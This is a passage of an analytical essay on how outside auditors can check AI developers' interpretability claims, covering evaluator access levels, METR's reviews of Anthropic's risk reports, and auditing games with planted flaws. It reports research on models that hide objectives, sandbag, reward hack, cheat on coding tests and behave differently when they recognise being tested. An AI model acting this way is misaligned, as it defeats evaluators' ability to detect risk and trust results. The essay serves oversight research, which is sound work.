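Much of the later discussion concerns how much access to give. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without saying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026 and matched them to phrases in the Code:

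| Level | What evaluators get | Matching phrase in the Code | What an auditor could do with the deception claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | "best practice" | Look for deceptive replies, but not read the feature |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | "the state of the art" | Read the feature, if she gets activations from the right layer |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | "more innovative" processes | Carry out all five steps, given enough time |

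The match is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They suggest AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the evaluation, which would include a release that depended on the deception claim. Auditors could still have too little time. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That might be long enough to check a label, but hardly long enough to train a new dictionary. Charnock and colleagues list evaluators' diverse expertise as a benefit of giving them access.

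Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, but define them differently. Their report for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, allows fine-tuning at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box access, so an audit "at AL2" could mean two different things. The report also lets evaluators read selected activations at AL2, but reserves full permission to alter a model's internals for AL3. The report, which Google supported, is mostly about security. It drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify risks such as model theft and to suggest safeguards. On skill, it mainly notes that the EU recognises a need to build expertise in a young sector.

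Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, recommends giving external evaluators activations by default when there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. Its main evidence is that models often recognise a test without mentioning it in their outputs. In an analysis of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5 per cent of the time and spoken awareness only 0.8 per cent of the time.

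Awareness of being tested can also change what a model does. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages about being tested from o3's written reasoning, and the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Apollo's most useful proposal for an auditor checking the deception claim is therefore that developers who can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested should let external evaluators do the same.

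Apollo also proposes parity: external evaluators should normally get the kinds of access the developer's own evaluators relied on. A developer that cited the deception feature would have to let the auditor read that feature. The rule is sensible and harder to evade than a fixed list of permissions, because the developer's own claims determine what it must share. Apollo has an interest in the rule, since it evaluates models for the leading developers and would gain the access it recommends. The proposal sets no requirement for what evaluators should be able to do with activations.

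### Levels of assurance

Access levels describe what auditors may examine, and Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how much the auditors' conclusions can establish. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, at which continuous auditing could rule out significant deception by the company. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information, relies less on what the company says and assesses the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

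This scale is useful for the deception claim because an auditor with complete access may still take a lot on trust. If she accepts the developer's dictionary and label and confirms that the feature was at zero, she has only checked a calculation. To claim more, she must collect her own deceptive replies and learn how the developer selected the feature. She would need something close to AAL-4 to rule out that the developer substituted a different model or hid an inconvenient dictionary.

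Brundage and colleagues are also more explicit about the people an audit needs, asking for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They suggest that organisations form consortia when none of them covers all four. They also want auditors to be able to choose their own criteria and not just confirm the company's preferred measurements. An auditor needs considerable skill to do this, because she has to know which measurements the developer could have made but didn't.

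### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews show how much skilled outsiders can check when they have some non-public evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR had the unredacted report, its own measurements of the model's capabilities, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, but it does not list the model's activations among its evidence.

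One of Anthropic's claims closely resembled the claim about the deception feature. Anthropic said its assessment, which included interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. METR agreed, but it was uncertain about the further claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It was uncertain because it knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed and expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. None of METR's objections concerned the interpretability investigations. METR accepted a statement that rested partly on them, but readers can't tell whether anyone outside Anthropic had checked them.

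METR achieved a lot with general skill in weighing evidence, which doesn't require knowledge of circuits. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff members thought the model could be turned into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

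In response to METR's questions, Anthropic also said privately that its own experiments on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. It also recommended that Anthropic reserve some assessment techniques and never optimise against them. For the deception feature, that would mean never using it to train the model or to choose between training methods.

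In October, METR examined a later document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that Anthropic's assessment is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, though it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

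METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had access to non-public evidence, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed. Because they had only a document to work from, they could judge whether an argument was sound but could not rerun an experiment on a model's activations.

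METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. It said evaluators need independence and expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. The first results, in November, concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

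Giving METR better access didn't let others check more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. If an audit of the deception feature worked the same way, the public would learn the auditor's verdict but perhaps nothing about the replies the feature had missed.

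### Who decides whether the auditor gets in?

Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an evaluator is no real check on a company that can revoke its authority. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself.

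The criticism of METR's legal position is sound. The suggestion that METR can't provide a meaningful check goes too far, since a month later METR published a review in which it called Anthropic's report far from adequate on a central question. But criticising a report is easier than obstructing a profitable release, and nobody has seen what would happen if METR tried.

Legislation could give auditors access that does not depend on a developer's invitation. In "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the news outlet Transformer describes a US discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would still have to find people who could use that access. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 expert inspectors, as a precedent for on-site inspections. The agency is also a precedent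 for an inspectorate with its own expertise, though building one for neural networks would take time.

Rules that protect independence can make skilled auditors scarcer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Such periods are common in other industries and would reduce conflicts of interest, but they would also temporarily exclude some of the people who know most about a developer's dictionaries and how they fail.

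### Shared blind spots

An auditor can have no financial or social ties to a developer and still share its researchers' assumptions. If she learned interpretability in the same community, she can easily follow the developer's claim about deception. She may also take for granted that a feature is a direction, that the dictionary is good enough, and that a label based on the examples that activate the feature most is accurate. An auditor without this training might question all three assumptions but be unable to tell whether her doubts matter.

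Suppose the developer's methods and the auditor's methods each miss one case of deception in five. If their failures are independent, together they will miss only one case in 25. If the auditor uses the developer's dictionary in the same way, she will miss the same cases, and together they will still miss one in five. Her agreement would then be evidence that the developer calculated correctly and reported honestly, but not that the method works.

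A partial solution is to divide the work. One auditor could redo the developer's analysis, and a second could look for deception by other means, such as probes trained on different examples or fine-tuning meant to bring out hidden behaviour. The second auditor wouldn't have to believe in the deception feature. But if the two disagreed, someone would have to decide between them, and the people best able to do so might have the same training as the first auditor.

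Financial auditors face a similar problem. They learn the same accounting as the accountants whose work they check, and nobody suggests they should know less of it. The two sides can share a toolkit fairly safely because neither sets the standards alone. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for companies' accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board requires all registered auditors to follow common standards, as Casper and colleagues note, and the law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the oversight board, also guards against a shared outlook by requiring that exactly two of the board's five members be current or former certified accountants.

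AI auditing could borrow much from financial auditing. Lawmakers can bar auditors from owning shares in the developer, and let them choose their own tests, without knowing what a feature is. The technical standards are much harder to copy. Accounting rules define when a sale counts as revenue, but no accepted rule sets how often a feature may miss deception and still count as tracking it, or how much of an activation a dictionary may leave unexplained.

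Financial auditors can also get evidence from outside the company's books. They can count the stock in a warehouse or confirm a balance with the bank, whose records don't share the accounting department's mistakes. No third party can confirm that a model wasn't deceiving anyone. The closest substitute is probably a model in which researchers have planted a flaw, so that they know what an auditor should find.

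In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for the kind of auditing accountants do. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra argues that outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own opinions and judge the investigators too.

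Publication would help with blind spots that the developer and auditor share, because researchers trained in other traditions could examine the deceptive replies and propose explanations that neither had considered. Secrecy limits this kind of review. Even the Hugging Face investigation, which aimed for transparency, did not publish its prompts or code.

Fixing technical standards too early could make the problem worse. If a regulator approved one kind of dictionary, developers and auditors would both have a reason to stop looking for what it misses. A more modest standard could require the developer to say in advance what result would count against its claim, and to disclose which known cases of deception the feature missed, how much the dictionary leaves out and whether training used the feature. This wouldn't need an agreed definition of a feature. An ordinary auditor could check that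 the developer had answered, but a specialist would still have to judge whether the answers were good enough.

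## Can claims about circuits be tested without the specialists' vocabulary?

People who have never heard of an attention head can check whether a prediction about a chatbot's replies comes true. They can also count how often auditors find a flaw planted in a model, or read a description of the model's internals if researchers can write one in ordinary language. Specialists still influence the result in each case, because they make choices that outsiders can't easily judge.

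### Turning a claim into a prediction

Suppose a developer claims to have found the circuit that makes its chatbot go along with users' mistakes about dates. For example, when a user writes that the French Revolution began in 1798, the chatbot either corrects the date or repeats it. The developer's specialists use their account of the circuit to predict what the chatbot will do on 100 new prompts. They hand over their predictions before anyone runs the model on those prompts, and 90 are correct.

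Someone without the circuit account can notice that the chatbot usually corrects errors in famous dates and repeats errors in obscure ones. Predictions based on this simple rule are correct for 88 of the 100 prompts, compared with 90 for predictions based on the circuit account. An outsider can see how small that improvement is without knowing what a circuit is.

Even the specialists' two extra correct predictions could be luck. Only prompts on which the specialists and the simple rule disagree can show which predicts better. If they disagree on ten prompts, and the specialists are right on six and the rule on four, coin flips would do at least as well as the specialists 38 per cent of the time. With 1,000 prompts in total and the same proportions, the specialists would be right on 60 of these prompts and the rule on 40, and coin flips would do as well as the specialists only about 3 per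 cent of the time. The specialists' account would then probably be adding something, though not much. It could be worth more than the total suggests if all the extra successes involved one unusual kind of prompt.

The specialists have to commit themselves in advance because almost any account can survive if its owners may add exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of their definition of the field. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, takes this to mean that an explanation must yield testable predictions, and adds that it should be hard to vary. Suppose the chatbot corrects a wrong date for a battle when the specialists predicted that it would repeat it. They could rescue their account by adding "except for battles". The paper gives an explanation *E* the score

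$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc(*E*) is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and *k*(*E*) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. An exception for battles fits the old data better but makes the account more complicated, so it raises the score only if it improves the fit enough. Outsiders don't have to calculate this. If they insist on predictions in advance, nobody can add an exception for a failure that hasn't happened yet.

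A high score on the 100 prompts still wouldn't show that the chatbot works as the specialists think. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that match a model's outputs from explanations that match its steps. The difference matters in practice, since *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two research teams whose explanations of the same network both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To test the steps, specialists have to predict the results of interventions, and outsiders can check these predictions too. For example, specialists might predict that switching off the circuit will make the chatbot correct obscure dates without affecting its arithmetic.

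### Choices that need a specialist

Anyone can write prompts with wrong dates in them, but it takes a specialist to judge whether they exercise the circuit. The type of ablation is even harder for an outsider to assess. Suppose one attention head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt. Setting its output to zero removes something later layers rely on, so the chatbot may break down, but almost nothing changes if the output is replaced with its average. Depending on which ablation was used, a developer could truthfully report either that the head is essential or that it hardly matters.

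The choice of baseline can also decide the result. If the developer had compared its 90 correct predictions with coin tosses, the account would have looked excellent. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems, along with examples chosen because the method works on them. An outsider may not know which baseline is strong enough, but could publish some practice prompts and invite anyone to predict better than the specialists without using the circuit, which competitors would have good reason to attempt.

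Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions, and think a strong method should do well on all of them. For the invented chatbot, the results might look like this:

| Dimension | Question | Possible result for the dates circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when someone intervenes? | The heads with the highest scores have the largest effects when removed. |
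| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | The circuit has a clear effect on 60 of the 80 prompts on which the chatbot repeats a wrong date. |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Rewording the prompts leads to the same heads. |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | The chatbot repeats 20 wrong dates without the circuit, and 56 with only the circuit active. |
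| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | People predict 90 replies correctly with it and 88 without it. |

The necessity score is the share of the behaviour that disappears when someone removes the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{20}{80} = 0.75$$

Sufficiency is 56/80, or 0.7. For specificity, researchers compare the effect on the target behaviour with effects on other behaviours. If removing the circuit changes the repetition of wrong dates by 60 percentage points, arithmetic by 10 and translation by 5, specificity is 60/(60 + 10 + 5), or 0.8.

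An outsider can follow these calculations but can't tell from them whether 0.75 is good. Barez and colleagues recommend removing the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison. If the random removal gave a necessity score of 0.6, the circuit would look much less special. They also acknowledge that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis.

The result in the last row of the table depends on who makes the predictions. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers and opaque to experts in other fields, or the reverse. In the invented test, the developer's own specialists made the predictions. Historians who read the same account might misunderstand it and score below 88, worse than they would have done with the simple rule. A report of the result should therefore include who made the predictions as well as how many were right.

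### A large test with a baseline

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, using explanations of models' everyday behaviour. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B described a line of code that picks a random number from 2 to 11, and usually got the range wrong, for example giving it as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error rate fell from 26 in 30 replies to 1 in 30, so the misleading names apparently caused the error.

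An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The researchers then showed other agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents had only the conversation. Others could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences.

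None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models in the main test. The result was the same with predicting agents from other companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For one of the describing tools, an AI judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

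This is strong evidence against assuming that looking inside a model must help, but it doesn't test circuit explanations. The predictors were AI agents rather than people, and Karvonen and colleagues barred them from ablation and patching because intervening would have been close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The researchers suggest that recovering causes may require access to weights or circuits. They also point out that anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need the tool's prediction. Interpretability would be most useful for questions that can't be settled this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so.

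### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can create test cases with known answers by training a flaw into a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model they had trained to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

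"Three out of four" is easy to understand, but it is a small sample, and the teams can't try again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. The models had 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

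| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Automated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that start the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not need access to activations. White-box tools, which need that access, helped on some models. When the researchers planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with white-box tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools.

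A sparse autoencoder did produce one large improvement. With one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts using the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 using chat alone. But two tools that needed no white-box access raised this to 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, because the model was cheating on programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't find the cheating. It had access to relevant evidence but couldn't use it, much like an auditor who has a model's weights but no practice in reading circuits.

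Human auditors can fail even with good access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models, two of which the organisers had trained to hide their abilities in tests. With access to the models' internals, the team classified only one of the five correctly and suspected all three honest models. When it could also train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Probes would have improved the team's answers somewhat, but the team did not rely on them much because it found their results too hard to interpret and validate.

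### Reading a success rate

Outsiders should first check how a study defines success. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent make ten guesses about each model and counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but a developer who received ten accusations about its model, nine of them false, would think less of the auditor.

A success rate also means little without a false-alarm rate. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. When the model was prompted not to deny having goals, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk only 8 per cent of the time. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. Its false reports under the first prompt typically described a vague goal of keeping users engaged.

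False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw, and an auditor flags 90 per cent of the flawed models but also half of the sound ones. Among 1,000 models, she will flag 90 correctly and 450 wrongly. Five out of six of her flags will be wrong, although she could still report a detection rate of 90 per cent.

It is harder to judge whether the rate applies to flaws that nobody planted. Training a model narrowly on one hidden behaviour can leave unusual traces in its activations. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active when it begins to reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why activation-reading tools helped in earlier exercises with planted flaws but not in their own test. In the random-number case, the cause was in the prompt, so there was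 no out-of-place concept to find.

The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours using different combinations of training methods, and the average success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the interpretability of models with planted flaws depends strongly on how researchers train them. A developer could therefore make its auditors look good by planting flaws in a way that leaves obvious traces.

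Planted flaws aren't always easier to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their organisers trained the models to fool the auditors, which may have made the flaws harder to detect than accidental ones. Exercises with several kinds of planted flaw are probably the best available evidence of an auditor's skill. Outsiders can help choose the flaws, since a bank's staff, for example, will know which hidden behaviours would be expensive, but only specialists can plant them convincingly.

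### Describing activations in ordinary language

A circuit claim would be easier to test if it could be translated into ordinary language. One approach, Patchscopes, uses the model to put its own activations into words. As Barez and colleagues explain, the researcher writes a prompt with a simple pattern, such as several words each followed by a copy of itself, and ends it with a question mark. The researcher then replaces the activation at the question mark with the one being studied. If the model continues with "London", the activation probably contained information about London. However, the model wasn't trained to interpret transplanted activations, so its output may omit or distort some of what they contain.

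Another method, LatentQA, trains a second model to describe the first model's activations. The researchers give the first model an instruction, for example to sound triumphant in its next reply, and save one of its activations. They pair this activation with a question about how the first model will respond and with the correct answer. After training on many such examples, the second model can answer questions about activations it hasn't seen. The activation oracle, one of the describing tools in Karvonen and colleagues' test, works similarly but learns from more varied examples.

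With such a tool, an outsider could ask whether a model is trying to deceive a user and get a clear answer, but that answer might have little to do with how the model works. The describing model can reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then infer an explanation from the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common. Anyone who had read the conversation could write an explanation such as "the assistant is being careful because the user sounds upset."

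Karvonen and colleagues tested this by comparing the tool with someone who had read only the conversation. They also looked at four published cases in which the other describing tool, a natural-language autoencoder, had helped researchers explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with their responses left in Russian. The AI model Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools may still be useful for suggesting ideas to test, but a fluent description needs the same kind of scoring as the invented account of the dates circuit.

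### New words for machine concepts

Translation may also fail because a model's concepts don't match any existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that familiar labels hide the difference. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

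A long enough description in ordinary English might do the job of a new word. The paper accepts that this may be possible, but compares it to having no word for "house" and describing one each time, which would also prevent people from forming combinations such as "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it doesn't support the paper's title, because if long descriptions work, our existing vocabulary is adequate, though inconvenient.

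Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The researchers give the new word *w* an initial vector of its own, called an embedding and written $E_w$, and freeze everything else in the model. They then collect prompts *x* that contain the word, each with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, and adjust the embedding to make the average loss as small as possible:

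$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

The loss *L* is small when the model favours the preferred response, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. Because training changes nothing else, the model responds to prompts without the word exactly as before.

In two of their examples, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Gemma a human concept. One was response length, which the model was bad at controlling. When they asked it to "ensure" that a response had 600 to 1,000 words, it never did so on their test questions. When they replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on responses of the right length, many more responses met the requirement.

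The researchers' other new word is a request for variety. They had Gemma repeatedly guess a number between 1 and 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten guesses 69 per cent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the right number was about 20 per cent even after 100 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

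These words give people more control over a model but don't explain anything about it. A third word was meant to capture what Gemma rates as a good response. The researchers had Gemma score its responses, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This fits their finding that the responses Gemma scored lowest were often refusals. The word helped to reveal this preference, although people could also have found it by reading the scores.

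### Asking a model what a new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain such words. They had trained one word on deliberately wrong answers, and Gemma described it as standing for answers that lack complete, coherent or meaningful content. This was surprising because the training included examples of these answers but no description of them.

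To test the explanations, the researchers replaced the new word in a prompt with Gemma's description of it and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. In the table below, 0 per cent means Gemma behaved as usual and 100 per cent means it matched the training examples.

| What the new word asks for | New word | Long description | Best single-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer of one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
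| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| A wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words on average, which counts against the claim that ordinary language can't express these concepts. But these were simple concepts that people already had words for, so the result may not apply to unfamiliar ones. Also, a stronger model wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that the stronger model based its description for "like" on how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than on anything in those answers about it.

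Some of the synonyms worked on the models but made no sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant a one-sentence answer. The researchers assumed this was a mistake, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an informal account of this research, adds that "lack" reproduced the new word's terse tone better than an explicit request for one sentence did.

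"Lack" therefore passes the researchers' test but would fail de Regt's, because no English speaker would expect a "lack" answer to be short. The researchers' test shows whether a description works on a model, not whether a person can understand it. An auditor who relied on it could approve a description that was accurate for the model but misleading to human readers.

### Who could use the new words?

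Anyone could type a newly trained word into a prompt without knowing what an activation is, so new words would let many more people experiment with a model. They could see how a word changes the model's replies, but this wouldn't show them which attention heads were involved or how the circuit works. Training fits the word to pairs of responses, so whoever chooses the pairs decides what it means. For example, a word trained on a developer's examples of deception would reflect that developer's idea of deception.

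The new words could also become a specialist vocabulary that is harder to learn than the present one. People who know what a residual stream is can use the term for any ordinary transformer, but an embedding trained for Gemma works only in Gemma, so other models would need their own words. A word for what one model rates as good could mean something else in the next version.

However, the specialists might instead be people who know a model's subject rather than neural networks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite a study in which four top chess grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Their knowledge of chess prepared them, because the concepts were only slightly beyond what they already knew. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts its user starts with and on what the user wants to do. A fraud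 investigator, for example, might learn what a bank's model treats as suspicious more easily than an interpretability researcher would.

Hewitt and his co-authors measured how their new words changed models' responses, but not whether people could learn what the words meant. Researchers could test this by showing people twenty responses that Gemma rates as good and twenty that it doesn't, then asking them to sort twenty more.
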